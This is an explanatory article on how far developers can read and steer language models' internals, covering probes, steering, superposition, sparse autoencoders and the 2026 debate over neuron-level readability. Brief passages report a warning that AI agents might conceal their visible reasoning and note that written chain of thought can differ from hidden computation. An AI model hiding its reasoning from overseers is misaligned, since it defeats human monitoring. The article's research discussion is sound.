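# How far developers can read and steer the internal representations of large language models

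## What developers can and cannot read inside a language model

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well, rather than writing the rules for prediction themselves. Anyone with a copy of the finished model can inspect all of these numbers and record every intermediate number it computes while producing an answer, but nobody can yet fully explain what the numbers stand for or how they produce the answer.

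Interpretability research works on this gap, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the model's internal computation. Researchers can already find internal patterns that match recognisable concepts, and can change the model's behaviour by turning some of these patterns up or down. They disagree about how opaque models still are. The disagreement intensified in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can read most of the individual units inside a modern model. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an American interpretability startup, and the earlier research he now disputes includes some of his own.

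### How text becomes vectors

Most leading language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 1,600 numbers. Current models use longer vectors.

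From there the model keeps one running vector for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: in "the capital of France is", attention is how information about "France" reaches the position of "is", where the model has to predict the next word. The other part, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer therefore does this:

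new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so the final vector is the starting vector plus 96 additions, two per layer. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the final vector with that token's stored vector, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It appends that token to the text and runs again.

The MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple fixed function, which turns most negative sums into zero or nearly zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation for that token. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by the activation and adds the product to the stream. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each layer and 307,200 in all, the count given in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Many newer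 models use a gated neuron, which multiplies two such sums together. Its activation can be strongly negative, which reverses the output vector it adds to the stream.

The inputs that activate a neuron can look quite different from the vector it adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model made by Meta. One neuron in layer 28 pushes the model towards the token "John" after a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and after a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the prompts would conclude that the neuron has two unrelated jobs, one involving hacking and the other scripture. An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

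Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, from an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out that the label depends partly on what the observer counts as one concept, and that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share something once one understands the computation they serve. Researchers now dispute whether the cat-and-car neuron's responses are unrelated.

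Polysemantic neurons led much of the field to replace the neuron with the feature as its basic unit. A feature is an internal pattern that researchers take to stand for one concept. It is usually a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed mixture of many entries in the activation vector. A model could hold more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap, a hypothesis known as superposition.

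### What developers can record

The people who run a language model can print every weight (the numbers set by training) and log every activation. For GPT-2 XL, a text of 1,000 tokens yields about 307 million neuron activations, all exact. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, which no neuroscientist has. Yet these numbers are not an explanation of how the model works, and a person who had all of them would struggle to use them to predict its response to a new prompt.

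Language models are hard to read because their weights come from training rather than from a programmer. The weights start as random values. The model predicts the next token of some text, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely, and this repeats trillions of times. Developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, but not the mechanisms that result. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that these systems are grown more than built. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* contrasts them with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, and one can find the lines of code responsible. There are no such lines for how a language model summarises a financial document.

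Outsiders can download the weights of open models such as Llama and Qwen, so much of the published research uses those. Usually only the developer can inspect the internals of the largest commercial models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether the newest techniques work on AI labs' models whose architectures are not public.

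Many current systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call a chain of thought, but this text does not show the model's internal representations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces an example in which a model works on a riddle about something that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. The written steps try out a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then settle on the coffee bean. The model produced each word as a next-token prediction, and the text does not contain the vectors behind the word "pencil", so a reader cannot tell from it whether the activations already favoured coffee at that point. The written steps are often informative, and they affect the answer because each token becomes input for the next, but the reasoning they describe can differ from the hidden computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's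 chief scientist, warned in autumn 2026 that AI agents might now be able to conceal their visible reasoning, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*, a Romanian news item that relays Business Insider.

### Three standards of reading

Researchers who claim to "read" a model may mean very different levels of understanding. The most modest is detection, which means showing that some information is present in the activations. Localization is harder because it requires identifying which neurons, features or layers carry the information when the model uses it. Explanation requires describing the computation well enough to predict what the model will do with untested inputs.

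Detection is often easy. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. In *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, a set of seminar slides from June 2026, Jin and Harrasse describe an even simpler method. The experimenters collected questions that require memory ("What is the capital of the USA?") and questions that require working something out ("What is (5+2)*3?"). They averaged the model's activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a new activation's position along it indicates whether the model is doing something more like recall or more like reasoning.

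A successful probe is only limited evidence about what a model represents or uses, a point Jin and Harrasse summarize as "Decodable ≠ used ≠ real." With only 1,000 vectors of 1,600 entries each, a flat boundary can separate the vectors into two groups under almost any labelling, including labels assigned by coin toss. Testing the probe on fresh examples catches that error, but the model may still not use the information the probe finds. Researchers check for this by removing that information and seeing whether the model's predictions change, and sometimes they do not.

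Identifying what a model's components do requires intervening on them. In one common technique, researchers run the model on one prompt, record the activations of certain components, and paste them into a run on a different prompt. If the second run then produces the first prompt's answer, those components probably hold the relevant information. Researchers have located facts inside models this way, but Quanta Magazine reports that the results can mislead. Even when strong evidence places a concept in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes change the model's knowledge of it by altering a different part. Models also contain separate clusters of components that do the same thing. And when researchers switch off one part, others sometimes take over its function, so removing an important component can have no visible effect.

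Correctly naming a model's internal parts is not enough to explain its behavior, as a task in the slides of Jin and Harrasse shows. A user writes, "Redefine pi as 500. Q: What is the first digit of pi?" The correct reply is 5, and GPT-3.5 got it wrong in November 2023. The researchers attribute the error to a conflict between two mechanisms, one that recalls what training data said about pi and one that follows the redefinition in the prompt. A developer could identify both mechanisms perfectly and still be unable to predict the answer, because it depends on which mechanism is stronger in that case. The researchers varied the wording of similar conflicts, counted how often each mechanism determined the answer, and concluded that recall is stronger in larger models. This finding explains part of the behavior, but it describes a tendency across many prompts and can't predict the answer to a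 particular one.

In an example from Amodei's essay, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates and triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Researchers call a connected set of parts like this a circuit. They can test such an account by replacing the Texas feature with one for California, which should change the answer to Sacramento. At the time of the essay, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

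The same distinction applies to single neurons. Tigges and colleagues write a short description of a neuron and test whether another model can use it to predict when the neuron will fire. This is a much stricter test than asking whether the description sounds plausible, and a description that passes is justified. But it predicts only when that neuron fires, and the model's behaviour comes from a great many neurons at once. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raises this worry in the Hindustan Times article. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

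### Reading and changing one direction

A small calculation makes the difference between reading a model and changing it concrete. Take a residual stream with only three entries, and suppose that for some token it holds

h = (3, 1, 0)

Suppose also that researchers have compared formal with informal text and found a direction that seems to stand for formality:

v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

This vector has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. We read h along v by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.6. A probe would compare this reading with a threshold.

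Ablating the direction means subtracting the part of h that lies along it, which is 2.6 × v = (1.56, 2.08, 0). This leaves (1.44, −1.08, 0), whose reading along v is zero. Steering in the direction means adding a multiple of v. For example, adding 4v = (2.4, 3.2, 0) to h gives (5.4, 4.2, 0), whose reading along v is 6.6. The last column of the table shows the reading along a second direction, (1, 0, 0), which might represent another concept.

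| Edit | Resulting vector | Reading along v | Reading along (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 0) | 2.6 | 3 |
| Ablate v | (1.44, −1.08, 0) | 0 | 1.44 |
| Add 4v | (5.4, 4.2, 0) | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Adding 4v raised the reading by exactly 4, as it would for any vector v of length 1, even a random one. The increase follows from arithmetic and is not evidence about formality. The reading for the other concept also changed, unintentionally, because its direction overlaps with v. It would have stayed the same only if the two directions were at right angles.

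If the edited model writes more formally, the researchers have learned that its later layers respond to v in a useful way. Because they added v themselves, they have not detected a signal that was already in the model. They also don't know which parts of the model normally produce formality, or how the same edit would affect a poem or an answer to a legal question. A change in behaviour can support conclusions about these questions only with the right comparisons, such as a test with a random vector of equal length or a prediction written down beforehand.

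Developers routinely change a model's behaviour without looking inside it, by training it further or changing the instructions in its prompt. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes present practice as poking and prodding a model and observing the result, with no real understanding of why it did or did not work.

### What developers and official bodies say about the gap

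"We do not understand how our own AI creations work," Amodei writes, and he calls this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. The Hyperdimensional essay disagrees, because people ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. Amodei is milder in his footnotes, where he lists economies, snowflakes and human brain development among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail.

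Amodei also has practical reasons for concern that don't depend on the precedent. Developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot use them to predict harmful behaviour, so they struggle to rule it out. They learn about each new way of tricking a model past its safeguards only after somebody has found it. The opacity is also a legal obstacle in some fields, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires decisions to be explained. Amodei has a stake in interpretability, since Anthropic invests heavily in it and he says the company hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it. That stake might make him more optimistic about what interpretability can achieve, including the goal that it should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but it gives him less reason to exaggerate how little Anthropic understands its own product.

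The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February, reaches an assessment close to his. It belongs to a series that governments commissioned after the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. According to the report, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. Models have billions or trillions of weights and represent information in a highly distributed way across neurons, which makes it hard to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour. Existing techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when people use them incorrectly. As a result, computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer Weekly highlighted a related passage in the report,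 which notes that it is often hard, "even for developers", to predict why models acquire new capabilities and behave as they do.

Both statements concern explanation, the most demanding of the three standards. Amodei complains that nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why a model chooses one word over another, and the Safety Report's statement is about tracing an input through to an output. Neither contradicts the fact that researchers can detect a good deal of information in activations and name some of the parts that carry it. Both predate the neuron findings of October and November 2026, which challenge the premise that information is spread too thinly to read one neuron at a time.

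### Four views of how deep the opacity goes

Researchers who accept everything above still draw four different conclusions from it.

Some people, including Amodei in his essay, hold that a model's concepts are spread across many neurons, so developers must train a second network to extract the concepts before they can read them.

Other researchers, including Cammarata, think most individual neurons can be understood directly, and that they seemed unreadable because of poor tools and some misread early examples. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support by showing that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the extracted features.

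A more pessimistic view is that no short explanation of a whole model exists, whatever units researchers use to describe it, because too much of what the model does is detail that can't be simplified.

Some researchers are content not to explain the whole model, because they think a partial reading can be good enough for a particular job, such as flagging a dangerous request.

Experiments can help decide between neurons and extracted features as units of study by checking how much of the computation each accounts for and whether different methods find the same parts. The pessimists' claim depends on whether the unreadable remainder is noise or produces the important behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". It is consistent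 to believe both that most neurons have a describable main function and that the descriptions will never provide a guarantee. Whether anyone needs that guarantee depends on the task and on whether steering a feature changes only what the developer meant to change.

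## The view that concepts are spread across neurons and must be extracted

In a small language model that Anthropic trained for research, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, cite this neuron as a reason not to treat neurons as the units of explanation.

Text refers to far more people, places, languages and programming errors than a layer has neurons, but any one passage mentions very few of them. On this view, a network can therefore let many concepts share the same neurons, as long as those concepts seldom appear together. Each concept then corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations, and someone who looks at a single neuron sees only fragments of many concepts. To read the concepts, researchers train a second network to recover the directions.

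For this to work, training has to produce that kind of sharing, and the second network has to be able to undo it.

### Why a network would store more features than it has room for

A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at exact right angles to one another. If the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n, so a vector of 1,600 numbers could in principle hold far more than 1,600 features. The overlaps cause interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature.

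Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built tiny networks to study this trade-off. Such a network receives a list x of feature values, squeezes it into a shorter vector h, and tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes a reading along every feature's direction, as the earlier calculation did for formality. The vector b adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared difference between x and x' small, with more weight on the more important features.

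Take three features and only two dimensions, and place the features' directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two different directions is −0.5. With b set to zero, the network does the following.

| Features x | Stored vector h | Readings before ReLU | Recovered x' |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
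| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.866) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, they weaken each other, and the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

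Whether the packing is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. Suppose, more simply than in the paper, that each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The triangle has a squared error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and not store the third. Its best output for the missing feature is the constant p, which gives an average error of p − p².

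| How often each feature is active | Average error, three features packed | Average error, two stored and one dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 33.3% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Packing has a lower error than the alternative once each feature is active less than a third of the time. When each feature is active 1% of the time, packing's error is about 65 times smaller, because the collisions that cause it are very rare, while the alternative still loses the third feature every time it occurs.

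Elhage and colleagues let training set the directions. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When all five were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. According to the paper, an equilateral triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, however rare the features were, because they could not remove the interference between features.

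These results show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that it happens in language models, because the researchers generated the data themselves and made its features rare by design. They write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspect that the neat polygons are at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found this when they tried to prevent mixed neurons by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once. The neurons stayed mixed, for a reason that a small example can show. In the example, there are four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A but must split its prediction evenly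 among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, is then ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens and the loss is only ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the mixed neuron.

A mixed neuron does not prove that clean features underlie it. In this example, no second network could separate A from B, because the neuron's activation is the same for both. The extraction view holds only if the pattern across neurons preserves the distinction between concepts, which researchers can test by trying to extract it.

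### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features have to be rare for superposition to arise, their rarity may also help researchers find them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument and looks for a set of directions such that a sum of only a few of them can rebuild each activation vector. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does it approximately, and each entry in its dictionary is called a latent. Latents have a separate name because the autoencoder learns them, and they may or may not match features that the language model uses.

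Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and store its activations at one point, for example the neurons of one MLP layer. They then train the autoencoder to pass each activation vector a through two steps:

f = ReLU(Ea + e)

â = Df + d

The encoder, E, turns the vector into a much longer list, f, which holds one number per latent, called its activation. Each column of the decoder, D, is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds the results to get â, the rebuilt vector. Training also sets the constants e and d.

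Suppose the dictionary contains the triangle's three directions, w₁, w₂ and w₃, the encoder measures its input along the same directions, and the constants are zero. For the vector (1, 0), the encoder outputs (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly. For (0.5, 0.866), which feature 1 and feature 2 produce together, the encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right latents are active, but at half their proper strength, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.433), half the original vector.

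Training adjusts the weights to minimise two quantities at once:

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The reconstruction term on the left is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The reconstruction error, the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, strongly affects how much of a model this method explains. The sparsity penalty on the right is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by λ, which the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild every vector perfectly and reveal nothing new, for instance by giving each neuron one latent for its positive values and another for its negative ones. Researchers also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

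This form of penalty is meant to switch off unneeded latents, but it also weakens the ones that should be active. If a single latent should have the activation 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

Later designs separate the two jobs. A top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest entries of f, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty on the size of the entries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. The penalty depends on how many latents are active, not on how strongly they are active.

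All these rules favor short descriptions, but the shortest description may not be the one the language model uses. In the triangle, features 1 and 2 together produce a vector of length 1. Reconstructing it exactly with separate latents requires two of them at activation 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. An additional latent pointing in the combined direction can reconstruct the same vector with a penalty of only λ. If the two features occur together often enough, training may therefore add a latent for "1 and 2 together", even though the network that produced the vector stores only 1 and 2. Researchers have observed this in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues list it among the open problems for real ones.

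Bricken and colleagues tried several classic, more powerful algorithms but settled on a simple encoder, a single matrix followed by a ReLU. They chose it partly because it could handle billions of examples and partly because they feared that a stronger algorithm might recover information that is present in the activations but that the language model cannot use, since the model's own layers are built much like the encoder.

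### How researchers label and check a latent

A newly trained latent is identified only by its number in a list. To label it, researchers collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and look for what they share, a step now mostly automated with another language model. McDougall and colleagues use a model to generate an explanation from some passages on which the latent fires and some on which it does not. The model then uses that explanation to predict which passages in a shuffled set make the latent fire. A vague or wrong label leads to wrong predictions. Latents that fire rarely tended to score slightly better on this test than latents that fire often.

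A label can pass testing without describing what the latent does. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, so it could pick up patterns in the text that don't influence the model's output. Bricken and colleagues therefore checked several latents much more thoroughly, including one they labelled "Arabic script".

Tokens in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was highly active, so the label "Arabic script" fits the strong activations well and the weak ones poorly. The latent also missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fired. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and a separate score for Arabic script was 0.74.

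The researchers then removed the latent's contribution, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the continuation turned towards Arabic script, consistent with the latent's label. The autoencoder's training had not used the model's output, so the agreement between when the latent fires and how it affects the output is evidence that the model uses this direction.

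They also checked that the autoencoder's Arabic latent did not just copy a single neuron. Among the 20 examples that most strongly activated each of the layer's 512 neurons, Arabic script appeared once. The latent's direction draws on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone examining this layer one neuron at a time would have missed the Arabic feature.

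That is the best single piece of evidence for the extraction view, but it comes from a favourable case. The researchers say they picked latents that were easy to check. A computer can recognise Arabic characters or a DNA sequence by simple rules, but there is no such rule for text about fantasy games, which another of their latents seemed to represent. The model also had only one layer, so its latents acted on the output almost directly. In a deep model, dozens of later layers can alter a latent's effect.

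### From a one-layer model to Claude and GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. The dictionary they studied in detail had 4,096 latents, including the Arabic one and others for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They argued that people could recognise a meaning in the typical latent, not only in the examples they highlighted.

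In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. Many of these latents were more abstract than any in the one-layer model. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, even though the autoencoder had been trained without images. Others responded to bugs in computer code, flattery or deception. To test the labels, the researchers had another Claude model rate how well the passages that activated a latent matched its description. They also changed the activations of some latents to see what the model then wrote. Changing the bridge latent in this way produced the well-known "Golden Gate Claude".

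In June 2024, OpenAI published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Gao and colleagues trained a top-k autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They focused less on individual discoveries and more on measuring the quality of a dictionary. Their tests included whether the dictionary contained latents for properties they expected the model to represent, and whether simple explanations could predict when a latent would fire.

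These results showed that the method works on more than toy models. But no one can read through a dictionary of 34 million entries, and finding a latent for deception does not establish that it fires whenever the model deceives.

### The state of the method in 2025 and 2026

The largest public collection of these tools is Google DeepMind's, released in December 2025 for Gemma 3, a family of open models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to the company's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. That is about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has.

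The collection covers every layer of every model in the family, including the chat-tuned versions. Each layer has autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Their dictionaries range from about 16,000 latents to a million at selected layers. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a dictionary of 262,000 latents for most purposes, with 30 to 60 of them active on a typical token.

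It also contains transcoders, a variant that learns to imitate what an MLP layer computes rather than copy a vector. A transcoder receives the layer's input and produces its output from a few active latents. Researchers can then trace how latents in one layer affect latents in a later one, and use these effects to build diagrams called attribution graphs.

Gemma Scope 2 also addresses absorption, a known flaw in dictionaries. As a dictionary grows, a general latent often stops firing on cases for which a more specific latent exists. A latent for European capitals, for example, might stop firing on Paris once Paris has its own latent, which would mislead anyone relying on the general latent's label. To counter this, Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, in which a small group of latents has to reconstruct the activations alone, then a larger group that includes the small one, and so on.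 This training favors keeping general concepts intact in the small group. Google DeepMind says the technique helps, but McDougall and colleagues leave open whether it also fixes feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a large dictionary.

Researchers have not yet agreed on how to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of quality, found none satisfactory, and used several rough indicators instead, including whether the latents looked meaningful to them. Two years later McDougall and colleagues still reported no consensus on a reliable metric. Reconstruction accuracy is easy to measure, but a dictionary can score well on it even when its latents make no sense.

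Enthusiasm has fallen even among the people who build the tools. Google DeepMind says in the announcement that the team has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it hopes that others will find the collection useful. McDougall and colleagues say they are more interested in applications, such as debugging strange behaviour, and call for comparisons with simpler methods. People have continued to put the tools to practical use. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, mention work that used sparse autoencoders to debug deployed models and to find candidate biomarkers in a model trained on epigenetic data.

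### Concepts that are not single directions

The days of the week do not fit the assumption made so far, that a concept is a single direction along which a model represents it more or less strongly. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days in a circle, and the months too. When they moved a model's activations to a different point on the circle, its answers to questions such as "What is two days from Monday?" changed accordingly.

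Representing the days of the week as a circle takes two dimensions. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. A measurement along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a second measurement at right angles to the first is needed to distinguish those two. The circle also makes arithmetic easy, since "two days later" is a turn of 103 degrees from any starting day. In May 2026 Goodfire reported a mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that performs addition on circular representations of numbers.

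Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, colours and years in the same model. They call these shapes manifolds. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, which suggests that it uses the shape.

An autoencoder can still rebuild such a shape, but it tends to split the shape into separate latents. Three latents at 120 degrees are enough to reach any point in a plane, but most points need two of them at once. With seven latents, one for each day, only one has to be active at a time. The sparsity rule therefore favours the seven if the dictionary has room for them. A researcher who reads the labels then finds separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, with nothing to indicate that they form a circle.

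Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents each shape required. Reconstructions kept improving as latents were added, well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. Many latents also overlapped instead of dividing the shape neatly between them, which the researchers call dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years with the same final digit, and others responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a similar example for temperature, with latents for "Cold weather and its effects" and extreme heat at opposite ends of the range. Both labels are accurate for their part of the range, but neither refers to a temperature scale.

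Defenders of extraction have responded by reading latents in groups. Bhalla and colleagues estimated whether each pair of latents tends to fire together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each fires and for its links with all the others. Exclusion can also show that latents are related, since the latents for Monday and Tuesday rarely fire on the same token. Clustering the latents on this basis recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political leaning without being told what to look for, along with an unexpected group that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Comparing the latents' directions, as earlier work had done, failed to recover the groups. The researchers call their method a workaround, because many latents respond to several things, which makes the statistics less clear.

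They also suggest that curved shapes explain several known failures of sparse autoencoders. Many different sets of latents may cover one circle equally well, which would explain why two training runs produce different dictionaries. If a latent covers only one patch of a curve, turning it up pushes the activation off the curve, to values the model does not normally produce. This explanation is plausible, but the paper demonstrates only the fragmentation, not that it caused those failures. The paper also began with concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, which were already good candidates for curves. The result therefore does not show how many of a language model's concepts resemble temperature rather than the Golden Gate Bridge.

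Some of the same researchers have since changed the extractor. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun replace the single latent with a block of up to 16 directions. The sparsity rule limits how many blocks are active, and the activation can take any position within an active block. Across 32,000 blocks trained on the image model DINOv3, most used the equivalent of two to four dimensions, and the researchers conclude that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional. Part of this result may come from the method, since a block with room for 16 directions could merge several related concepts. The researchers also note that images may favour multidimensional representations because a picture is a flat projection of a three-dimensional scene.

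The single neuron is still not the obvious unit of analysis. If anything, a concept that fills a plane is harder to find by looking at one neuron than a concept that lies along a line. In 2020, Cammarata and others described the curve detectors in an early image model as a family of neurons, each tuned to curves at one angle. Fel and colleagues re-examined the model and found one continuous space in which the angle varies smoothly. By their account, the neurons and the latents of a sparse autoencoder had both represented parts of this space.

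## The view that most individual neurons can be read directly

The neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars is in InceptionV1, the same early image model as the curve detectors. In passages reproduced in thezvi's newsletter commentary *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata recalls that he had looked hundreds of times at the images that activate it before he asked what one thing they might have in common. He decided almost at once that the neuron detects a V shape, which both a cat's face and the front of a car have in their outline.

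People can find a common thread in almost any set of pictures, so this reading needs support from other images. IBTimes UK reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times reports that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The old label fits these results badly, since a pool table is neither a cat nor a car. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like this, each tuned to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. As far as he knows, nobody had noticed them before.

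From this he makes the far broader claim that much of the field has been training second networks to separate concepts that were already separate in the original models.

### Why neurons looked unreadable

*Zoom In*, a 2020 essay that Cammarata wrote with Chris Olah and four others, described the neurons of InceptionV1 as surprisingly approachable. Researchers could watch the network assemble a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But the essay also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and his coauthors concluded that the network had stored the car there for later neurons to recover, and they used this circuit to introduce the idea of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, so the dog neurons weren't storing the car. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of none published by anyone else.

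His second argument comes from retraining the model. In the original InceptionV1, he and his colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata blames an architecture that overloaded the later layers and tools too weak to make sense of them. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with design changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars where the small ones had a single neuron for many kinds.

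The small versions matter most for the dispute because, if networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, the smallest network should have the most arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata reports broader concepts instead, though "easy to interpret" is his own judgement. The last layer of an image classifier also feeds directly into a list of named categories, which may favour neurons that people can name, while the middle layers of a language model don't feed directly into such a list.

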